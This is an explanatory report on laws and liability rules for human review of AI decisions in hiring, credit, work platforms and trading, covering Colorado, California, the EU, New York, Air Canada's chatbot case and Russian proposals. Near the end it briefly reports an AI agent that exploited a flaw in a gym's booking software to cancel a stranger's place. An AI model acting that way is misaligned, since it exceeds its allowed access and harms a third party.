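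EU lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's human oversight duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. McClune (2026) complains in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody has explained exactly how to provide the required oversight or who should do it.

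### Decisions that only a person may take

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as those for taxis and food delivery. It requires any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract to "be taken by a human being", even if the worker consents to an automated decision. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

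It also requires that the people who oversee the platform's systems have the training and authority to override automated decisions, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing their job. That protection matters if managers press staff to agree with the software, as UnitedHealth's managers allegedly did with their 1 per cent target. The platform must give a suspended worker written reasons and, if the worker asks for a review, reply within two weeks.

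A manager could formally make every decision by receiving a list of 200 accounts each morning and closing them all with one click. National authorities and courts will have to decide whether that satisfies the law. The Amsterdam ruling suggests that some judges would want to see what the manager had examined.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed a broader law against discrimination by algorithms in 2024. A federal lawsuit led to a stay of enforcement, mainly because the state was already negotiating a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits.

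The law applies if the output of an automated system "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor (a "non-de minimis factor") and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This is a much lower threshold than requiring the decision to be based "solely" on the output. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, objected to the lower threshold on the grounds that California's privacy rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

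Influence is hard to prove, because only the recruiter knows how much a score mattered. The attorney general therefore adopted rules in November 2026 that put the burden of proof on the business. Under these rules, an output such as a score or ranking is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the business reviews it before or while deciding (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). A recruiter who has seen an applicant's score cannot simply claim to have ignored it.

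The business can rebut the presumption by showing that the decider independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. It can also point to decisions that went against the output. In the rules' example, a hiring manager interviews every candidate, reads their work samples and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

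The attorney general's office had consulted on two versions of the test in August. According to Byte Back (2026), both allowed rebuttal, and the main difference was that the second made it easier for a business to use rebuttal to escape the law.

Decisions that went against the AI are doubtful evidence of effective human review. They show that reviewers can disagree with the AI, but the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study often disagreed with good recommendations. An employer could also have its staff override a few unimportant recommendations each month to build a record. Test cases with planted errors would be better evidence.

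A business that rebuts the presumption owes the applicant nothing under this law, because the law no longer covers the tool. This is reasonable, since an applicant whom a person has already assessed properly has less need of a second review. But the business is the first to judge whether its own review was good enough, and an applicant who gets no notice will usually not know there was a score to ask about.

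The law also excludes systems that only summarise or organise information for a person, as long as they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A tool whose summary mixes up two people's credit files could therefore be exempt, although it could mislead an officer as badly as a wrong score. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying, and most of the law does not apply to health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when they act as employers.

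### Notice and review in Colorado

If the law applies, the business must tell people in advance that it uses such a system. A prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the business must explain the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask how to correct wrong facts. They can also ask for "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

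Under the statute, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence available, must understand the main factors behind the output, and must not "default to the system output". According to Staney, the adopted rules also bar AI from assisting in the review. This prevents a second AI system from approving the work of the first, but it also rules out AI tools that could help a reviewer find a mistake.

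The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an early draft from August, proposed that businesses give specific reasons in their notices, such as a credit score and length of employment, and not just cite internal standards. If the system had inferred something about the applicant, the notice would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. On request, the business would also have to name every source of its data. The applicant with the mixed-up credit file could then find the error. The department later revised the draft, so these details may differ in the adopted rules.

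Lenders that send the notices required by federal credit law do not need to send a second notice if the federal one contains everything Colorado requires. The adopted rules also explicitly cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a business may decline a human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a business generally gets 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and that the department had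 published no estimate of compliance costs.

The start date for enforcement is also uncertain. Staney notes that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December, and that a court order in a case brought by the AI company xAI pauses enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Arnold & Porter describe the order as concerning the 2024 law, so it may not protect businesses from the new law for long, if at all.

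### California's corroboration rule

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It sets two requirements, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill before its passage. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, or to deactivate their account. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a human reviewer to investigate independently and collect supporting information, such as personnel files, examples of the person's work or interviews with witnesses.

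If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. California's requirement is easier to check than Colorado's because an inspector can look in a file for the supporting evidence, while Colorado's requirement that a reviewer not default to the output concerns the reviewer's state of mind.

According to an analysis of what appears to be an earlier version of SB 947, the duty once applied whenever an employer used an output "to assist" in the decision. The change to "primarily relies" leaves out many cases. An employer could argue that it relied mainly on a manager's opinion, even if the manager based that opinion on the score. Colorado's presumption deals with this problem, but SB 947 does not seem to have an equivalent.

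SmarterArticles, drawing on law firm summaries, reports that the worker gets a written notice after the decision and can ask for a description of the data used. The penalty is up to 500 dollars per violation. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, but workers cannot sue under it.

The penalty may be too small to give employers a reason to review decisions carefully. Suppose a proper investigation takes four hours at 40 dollars an hour, for a total of 160 dollars. If the state catches one violation in ten, a 500 dollar penalty averages only 50 dollars per skipped investigation. An employer that considered only this law would skip the investigation. In practice, it would also have to consider other legal claims and the cost of losing a good worker.

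### A rejected applicant and a dismissed worker

Suppose 200 people apply for a job as a claims handler. Software scores them all, and a recruiter who sees the scores interviews the top ten. An applicant ranked 60th hears nothing more. In another firm, a system flags a warehouse worker for scanning too few parcels over three weeks, and the firm dismisses her, although a faulty scanner caused the shortfall.

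| | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | Covered | Not covered |
| Dismissed worker | Covered | Covered |
| AI's role that triggers the human review | More than trivial, and it affects the outcome | The employer relies on it primarily |
| When a person must review | Afterwards, if the applicant or worker asks | Before the dismissal |
| Who enforces the law | The attorney general | The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

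In Colorado, the employer could probably rebut the presumption for the nine people it interviewed and rejected, but it could not do so for the applicant ranked 60th, because nobody looked at anything except her score. The right to a review therefore goes to the applicants who got the least human attention, who are also the largest group. If a fifth of the 190 applicants who got no interview asked for a review and each took 20 minutes, the employer would need nearly 13 hours. Reviewing all 190 would take about 63 hours.

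The review may come too late to get her the job. The employer has 30 days after rejecting her to send the notice. According to Staney, it must then confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Even if she asked on the day the notice arrived, she could wait 75 days from the rejection for an answer, and by then the employer would probably have hired someone else.

If she had applied in California, SB 947 would not help her, because it does not cover hiring. The state's privacy rules, which also take effect in January 2027, might help. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that these rules apply only if a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter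 who looked only at scores would probably fail the second condition. When the rules apply, the business must offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. This duty does not cover a tool used only to assess whether someone can do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

The warehouse worker would be better off in California, where the review must happen before she loses her job. Whether the review saves her job depends on which evidence the reviewer checks. If her manager's evaluation repeats the scanning rate, it will seem to confirm the flag while containing the same mistake. Repair records or an interview with a colleague could reveal the fault. The worker herself might explain it in a minute, so a firm that wanted the review to work would ask her first, even though SB 947 requires the employer to notify her only afterwards.

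In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour relations board that the company's system automatically generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied to press reports that supervisors could override the process, according to SmarterArticles. At one Baltimore warehouse that employed about 2,500 people, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year. The figures do not show how often supervisors overrode the system. Under SB 947, a similar employer in California would need a file of supporting evidence for each dismissal that relied primarily on the system.

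### Green's criticism

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies from several countries. Some banned decisions based solely on automation, some required that a person be able to override the algorithm, and others required some form of meaningful oversight. Green found that all of them relied on people to oversee algorithms well, which research suggested people mostly cannot do.

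Green's second point is that an agency can answer critics of a risky algorithm by promising that a person will check the results. This makes the algorithm seem acceptable, so the agency buys a tool it might otherwise have rejected. If the algorithm then does harm, the agency can blame the employee assigned to check it. Green concluded that policies requiring human review provide a false sense of security and legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them.

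Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people usually cannot avoid, but most of the argument also applies to a lender or an employer. The catch rates measured in later experiments, some of them very low, support his first point, as does the European Commission's experiment in which professionals passed on a biased system's preference for men. His second point has less direct evidence. To test it, researchers would need to know which systems firms would have rejected if nobody could promise human oversight.

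Some experiments also suggest that people can sometimes do this work. The stock controllers in the classroom game and the Chinese loan officers with good local knowledge corrected some mistakes. The evidence doesn't support a law that treats all human review as useless or one that treats it all as effective.

One reply to Green is to require evidence of real review, as Colorado does. Records of time spent, documents opened and authority to disagree would reveal an officer who approves every file in ten seconds, but not a diligent officer who spends nine minutes on each file and still misses most errors. A good review requires time and authority, but a business can prove its reviewers have both without knowing whether they catch any errors.

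Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight would work. The public and its representatives could then approve or reject the plan before the agency went ahead. Under a similar rule, a lender might test its officers with planted errors before using the system on real applicants. With 100 planted errors and a measured catch rate of 60 per cent, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show whether a reviewer is useful.

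Requiring proof in advance also has drawbacks. A small firm could not easily run such a test, and a large one would have to repeat it when the software or the staff changed. Regulators would have to set a pass mark, which no law described here does. They could begin with a few decisions that do serious harm when wrong, such as dismissals and refusals of essential care, and let suppliers test a standard review procedure for many small customers. Each customer would still have to show that its own staff followed the procedure and had enough time for it.

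### Limits set in advance

Computers can send orders in thousandths of a second, too fast for a person to review, so securities regulators in the United States require automated checks instead. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to a stock exchange. Their systems must block orders that exceed "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds", as well as orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to be duplicates.

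Under this rule, people still decide in advance how much the software may risk, and the software then makes each trade within those limits. The broker must keep the controls under its own direct and exclusive control, with few exceptions, and review them regularly. Its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading in August 2012 show what can happen when a firm does not connect its limits to its software. A technician had copied new trading code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. When the market opened, the eighth server ran a function the firm no longer used. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent out millions of other orders, which led to more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460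 million.

According to the SEC's 2013 order, the account that collected these trades had a limit of 2 million dollars, but the limit was not linked to any control that would stop the orders, so the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight relied on staff watching a screen that did not display the limit or raise an alarm. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

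The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking Rule 15c3-5, in its first case under the rule. The rule already required a pre-set limit on orders, which would have stopped most of the loss. Firms need to test these limits, which they can do simply by sending an order above the limit and checking that the software blocks it. Testing whether a loan officer really thinks about each file is much harder.

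Limits of this kind would suit refunds, discounts, payments and changes to live databases, where the harm can be identified by an amount or a forbidden action. They are less useful for refusals. A lender that normally refuses 15 of its 50 daily applicants could have the system stop and call a manager after 30 refusals in one day. This would catch a faulty update that refused nearly everybody, but not a system that wrongly refused two people a day, or 40 in a month of twenty working days. To find such errors, the lender would still need to review individual files or compare results across groups.

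### Whether firms comply

Most of these laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, offers some early evidence. It requires audits rather than human review, but whether it applies also depends on how much the software contributes to a decision. An employer that uses an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must then publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

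In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents as an applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have broken the law, but others may not have used such tools or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

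New York City's rules made it easy for employers' tools to fall outside the law. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives an AI score and an interview equal weight therefore needs no audit. Colorado's August draft used almost the same arrangement as an example of a hiring decision that requires a notice. In New York, adding a person to the process can remove the employer's duty to audit the tool, which is close to what Green feared.

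For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the New York audits. They concluded that the law had not created an effective system, partly because it left key terms unclear and let employers, suppliers and auditors decide what those terms meant in practice.

Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few applicants are likely to complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

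Colorado's presumption avoids one of New York's mistakes, because an employer that has seen a score cannot exclude itself from the law just by saying that a person decided. But Colorado's law, like New York's, depends on a public authority to find businesses that send no notices. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need two-fifths of a full-time employee. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many businesses failed to correct a violation in time.

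## Liability for harm when AI decides

A statute that requires human review depends on an authority to find the firms that ignore it, whereas liability law depends on injured people to bring claims. Under liability law, a business can divide decisions between people and AI however it likes, but it must pay for the harm that follows. A lender could dismiss all its loan officers if it expected to save more in wages than it would pay in compensation.

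### Letting firms choose and making them pay

The best argument for liability is that firms know their own processes. The insurer in the earlier example can measure its AI system's error rate and its reviewers' catch rate, while a legislator would have to guess both for every insurer. If the insurer must pay for all the harm it does, a review with a 60 per cent catch rate saves it 48 dollars per claim and costs about 9, so it will keep its reviewers even if no law requires them. If the system later improves so much that review costs more than it saves, the insurer can stop without waiting for lawmakers.

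Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each approach costs to run.

Many victims of a wrong decision would not sue, because they don't know that it was wrong or can't prove it. Suppose only one in ten of the insurer's harmed customers sues and wins. Reviewing a claim then saves the insurer 4.80 dollars instead of 48. The reviewer's time costs 6 dollars per claim, so the insurer drops the review. A court could correct for this by awarding ten times the harm, but only if it knew how many victims had not sued.

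Small losses spread over many people cause the same problem. A pricing agent that overcharges 200,000 customers by 15 dollars each does 3 million dollars of harm, but each customer has little reason to hire a lawyer. Customers can sometimes sue as a group, as the families in the nH Predict case hope to do, though such cases can take years.

Some firms could not pay for all the harm their AI might cause. Suppose a start-up with 1 million dollars runs an AI agent that has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing 10 million dollars of harm. The expected harm is 100,000 dollars a year, but the start-up can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is 10,000 dollars. A safeguard that costs 8,000 dollars and halves the risk would prevent 50,000 dollars of expected harm. Under strict liability, which makes a firm pay however careful it was, the safeguard saves the start-up only 5,000 dollars, so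 the start-up does not buy it. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm pays nothing, so the safeguard would save the start-up the full 10,000 dollars and be worth buying. Such a firm also has little reason to insure itself, because part of the premium would cover losses it could not have paid.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), an earlier theoretical paper, found that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone, because regulators know too little about the risks and firms may escape being sued or be unable to pay. For businesses that use AI, liability therefore looks most useful for losses that customers notice and can prove, such as a refund that never arrives, and weakest for wrongful refusals and rare disasters.

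### Developer or operator

The company that built the AI system could also be liable. De Chiara and colleagues model the choice between this developer and the operator, the expert or business that uses the system (the deployer, in the AI Act's terms). The operator can choose a safe action, which earns nothing extra and harms nobody, or a risky one, which earns more but may injure a third party. Events happen in this order:

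1. The developer decides how much to invest in making the system more reliable, which nobody else can see, and sets a price.
2. The operator sees the price, estimates the system's reliability and decides whether to buy.
3. The system recommends the safe or the risky action. Its answer may be a hallucination, a plausible answer without a sound basis, which in the model is right half the time by luck.
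4. The operator can pay to check the answer. A check exposes some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.
5. The operator acts, and whoever is liable pays for any harm.

If the operator is liable, it bears all the consequences of the decision, so it checks the system's output whenever checking is worth the cost. But the developer then has no reason to invest in improving the system, because the operator cannot see the improvement and will not pay extra for it. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the operator may follow the system blindly because someone else will pay for the harm. Operator liability can therefore make up for the lost investment only by getting the operator to check. If checking costs too much or finds too little, the operator will not check, and making the developer liable works at least as well.

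De Chiara and colleagues base one of their graphs on values that would fit an engineering firm with a new type of design. The design earns the firm $4 million, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it is unsafe, in which case it would do $20 million of harm to others and cost the firm $4 million in reputation. Without AI, the firm would reject the design, since its expected value in millions is 4 − 0.3 × 24, or −3.2. A check costs $0.2 million and exposes 80 per cent of hallucinations. The results below follow from the model's equations, with reliability as the share of answers that are not hallucinations.

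| Reliability before investment | Who is liable | Reliability after investment | Does the firm check? | Chance of harm | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Operator | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Operator | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 90% | Operator | 90% | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Developer | 98% | No | 0.3% | 2.60 |

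With a poor system, operator liability is better in every respect. With a system that starts at 80 per cent, developer liability produces the larger total gain even though harm is nearly three times as likely. The total counts the harm, but it also counts income from good designs, some of which the firm abandons when a check exposes a hallucination. A legislator who wanted the largest total gain would therefore switch to developer liability at about 65 per cent, while one who cared mainly about preventing harm would keep operators liable for longer. At 90 per cent the firm has stopped checking whoever is liable, and developer liability is better for both total gain and preventing harm.

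The table also shows that under operator liability, improving the system from 80 to 90 per cent raises the chance of harm from 0.6 to 1.5 per cent, because the firm no longer thinks a check is worth the money. Better checking can be counterproductive too, since a liable developer that expects the operator to catch most hallucinations has less reason to prevent them.

This analysis depends heavily on the assumption that only the developer can tell how reliable the system is. If operators could tell too, they would pay more for a better system, and operator liability would give the best possible result. Independent tests with published error rates would therefore strengthen the case for making operators liable.

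De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer pays if the operator checked the AI's answer, and the operator pays if it didn't. This is close to a legal duty of human review, and it leads to too much checking. If nobody can prove what a check found, an operator with little reputation to lose might find a hallucination and go ahead anyway, knowing the developer will pay. A court applying this rule would need records of what reviewers found as well as proof that they checked.

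Another common idea is to hold liable whichever party could have prevented the harm more cheaply. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, show that this can fail when neither party knows the other's costs. When either party takes care, both are less likely to be held liable, so each is tempted to rely on the other and both take too little care.

The model by De Chiara and colleagues is theoretical, and it assumes that the liable party can always pay. It also assumes that the safe action harms nobody, but a lender or insurer that takes the cautious option and refuses a loan or a claim often harms the person it turns down. The model therefore fits decisions to go ahead with something risky much better than decisions to turn somebody down.

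### What a court would make of a nominal reviewer

Negligence claims usually depend on whether the business took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in a 1947 case: a business should take a precaution if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the formula to people who oversee AI.

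Suppose the insurer's reviewer approves each claim within seconds and catches only 5 per cent of the errors. With an error rate of 4 per cent and 2,000 dollars of harm per error, the expected harm after this review is 76 dollars per claim. Careful review that catches 60 per cent of the errors would reduce it to 32 dollars. This would prevent another 44 dollars of harm for at most 9 dollars, so the insurer is negligent. The fact that a person signed every claim is no defence, because the signature hardly changed the probability of harm.

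If the system made errors in only 0.4 per cent of claims, careful review would prevent 4.40 dollars of additional harm per claim, which is less than the review would cost. The insurer would then not be negligent for having a nominal reviewer, or for having none. The Hand test therefore allows full automation in some cases where a statute would require a human reviewer, but under the test a reviewer who makes no difference does not count in the insurer's favour.

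Htin sees a difficulty where an AI system detects what people cannot. If a hospital uses a system because it finds tumours that no doctor can see, asking a doctor to verify each result imposes an almost infinite burden. A court applying the formula might then find nobody negligent. But another precaution, testing the system on old scans with known outcomes, might cost little, and a patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital should have taken it.

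Courts seldom know the probability of harm (P) or the size of the loss (L), and after an accident they may assume that somebody was careless. Htin proposes that firms report serious AI failures and near misses to a central database, so that courts and insurers could estimate the risks. Deployers would have to train reviewers on the system's failures and give them real influence, instead of employing what Htin calls a "warm body". If a harm could not be explained, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.

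The last proposal is easier to apply than the Hand formula, but it could reward paperwork. A developer can document every step of a standard process and still sell a system that wrongly refuses thousands of people. Error rates from realistic tests would be better evidence of care.

### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known ruling on a business whose chatbot misled a customer concerns a small airfare refund. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

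In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 dollars in damages, or 812.02 dollars with interest and fees.

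The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt reasonable care, its chatbot gave a misleading answer, and Moffatt reasonably relied on that answer and lost money. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. But it did not make businesses liable for every chatbot mistake. Air Canada supplied no information about how its chatbot worked, and relied on contract terms without producing them. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence, although the tribunal did not say how much testing would be enough.

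The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a private law mailing list, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. The case also shows the weakness of relying on lawsuits, since most customers would probably have given up. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer, wrote to the airline for months and argued the case without a lawyer, for 650 dollars.

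### Product liability in the European Union

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person can hold a manufacturer liable without proving that anyone was at fault. The person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. This includes software that customers use over the internet, according to the directive's preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*.

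A manufacturer remains liable for harm caused by a defect in its AI even if a person approved the AI's decision. Suppose a pharmacy uses AI software to check prescriptions, a defect makes the software pass a dangerous dose, and the pharmacist signs it off. The manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same, because the directive does not let a third party's act or omission reduce it. A contract cannot limit it either. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the compensation from the pharmacy under national law.

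The directive covers the pharmacy itself only if the pharmacy counts as a manufacturer. It would count as one if it had developed the software for its own use, and it could if it had altered a purchased system enough to create a new hazard. Otherwise, its liability falls under national negligence law and depends on whether it gave its pharmacist enough time and information.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can get a court order requiring the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove the opposite.

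These advantages apply only to some kinds of harm. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and loss or corruption of data, except data used for work at all. It does not cover a wrongly refused loan, a rejected job application or an inflated price. A business whose AI agent deleted its customer database would have no claim under the directive either. People harmed in these ways must rely on other law, such as contract, discrimination or data protection law.

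The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have helped some claimants. It would have reduced the evidence they needed, let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the harm (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). The European Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it expected no agreement, and the formal notice followed on 6 October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

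As a result, national law governs claims that depend on fault, as Baker McKenzie (2026) notes. If a lender refuses an applicant because of a mixed-up credit file, the applicant may face a different burden of proof in France than in Poland.

### Contracts made by AI agents

An AI agent can also commit a business to a contract. In most American states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets two computer programs form a contract even if no person has read the terms. Disputes are more likely when an agent exceeds its limits. Suppose a retailer limits its purchasing agent to $10,000 per order, but the agent orders $14,000 worth of chairs. The supplier could not see the limit and has already made the chairs.

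*AI Technologies and Contractual Obligations* (Demchenko and Frolovskaya, 2026) proposes a new article of the Russian Civil Code on such deals. An AI system's actions would count as a transaction if they stayed within parameters set in advance and the business had clearly shown its consent by activating the system. Under this rule, the retailer could probably refuse the chairs. The proposal would protect businesses from agents that exceed their limits, but it would also let them get out of bad deals by citing a setting that nobody else could see. The ordinary law of agency in many countries protects the supplier better, because a contract binds the business if its own conduct reasonably led the supplier to believe that the agent had authority. The retailer could avoid the problem by stating the limit on every order.

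Russian courts have been cautious about contracts written as computer code. In 2023 an appeal court refused to treat a blockchain transaction as acceptance of an offer to sell a car, and asked for a conventional written document. In February 2026 another court upheld a ruling that disregarded one party's claim to have worked under a "smart contract", a program that carries out agreed terms automatically. The court held that a contractor is as responsible for third parties it brings in as it is for itself. Demchenko and Frolovskaya would extend this principle to the owners of AI agents, though neither case involved an AI agent.

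They also want liability to depend on how independently the system acts. If it completes transactions without a person, its owner would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance, but could reclaim money from the developer if a programming error caused the harm. If the system only advises, as when it produces a credit score and a loan officer makes the final decision, the parties would share liability according to their mistakes. A user who departed from a reasonable recommendation would be liable for the resulting losses.

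Both rules could encourage review in name only. A lender could avoid strict liability by having an officer sign each decision, and the officer would be safest agreeing with the system every time. The proposal would work better if the strict rule applied whenever the system had real authority, regardless of who signed.

A bill that Russia's digital ministry presented in March 2026 would divide liability among the developer, operator, owner and user in proportion to their fault. But according to Demchenko and Frolovskaya, the bill does not regulate contracts.

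### A legal status for AI

Other Russian scholars would change the legal status of the AI system. Shirkova and Podgaynaya (2025), in *Evolution of the Contractual Process of Economic Relations*, accept Kazantsev's view that AI is for now a tool and not a party to contracts, but they see problems with holding any of the usual parties liable. The person who signed a general agreement to use the AI may have no real control over what it does. One company may have developed the system while another runs it and a third supplies its data. Working out how much each company's fault affected the result could be slow, expensive and sometimes impossible.

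One proposal would add the concept of a "digital agent" or "autonomous intermediary" to the Civil Code, set standards for using AI in contract work, and certify systems that meet technical and legal requirements. Developers would be liable for defects in the software and users for poor supervision or unsuitable use, while insurance would cover losses from AI errors.

The new status is the least developed part of this plan. Shirkova and Podgaynaya do not specify what rights, duties or property a digital agent would have. If the term only describes software through which a business acts, it could help courts decide when a contract binds that business. If the status creates a separate legal person, which is close to what Air Canada seemed to argue, the victim may have a claim against something that owns nothing. Certification does not depend on the new status, and it could give buyers the information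 about reliability that they lack in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency in Tort Law*, argues that responsibility should stay with people. Kim calls the harm "AI-mediated" because somebody chose the data, trained the model, set its task and put it to use. People still have control, but it is spread among many of them, which makes causes hard to trace. The European Parliament raised the idea of a legal status for robots in 2017 and rejected it in 2020 for much the same reason.

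Kim describes two methods that courts have used when a loss has several possible causes. Suppose a customer loses 10,000 dollars, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the deployer caused the loss, 30 per cent that the developer did and 30 per cent that a data supplier did. Under the first method, a defendant pays only if it more probably than not caused the loss, so the customer gets nothing, because no probability exceeds 50 per cent. Under the second, each defendant pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the loss, so the customer receives 4,000 dollars from the deployer and 3,000 from each of the others. Proportional liability therefore suits long chains of AI suppliers better, although somebody still has to estimate the probabilities.

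Parts of Kim's technical argument are out of date. It relied on most systems being built for specific tasks, but agents now choose their own steps, and one used a flaw in a gym's booking software to cancel a stranger's place. Kim's conclusion still holds, because a person gave that agent its goal and its access. Kim leaves open the choice between negligence and strict liability, but negligence generally covers only harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The case for strict liability therefore gets stronger the more often agents do things that nobody expected.

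### The employee who takes the blame

Keeping responsibility with people can go wrong if it falls on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they could barely control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the company and its technology.

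Htin's example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The automated system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received probation. Watching television at the wheel was careless, so the driver deserved some of the blame. But Uber had designed a job that required staying alert for hours while a machine did nearly all the work, and Bainbridge had warned long before that people cannot do this.

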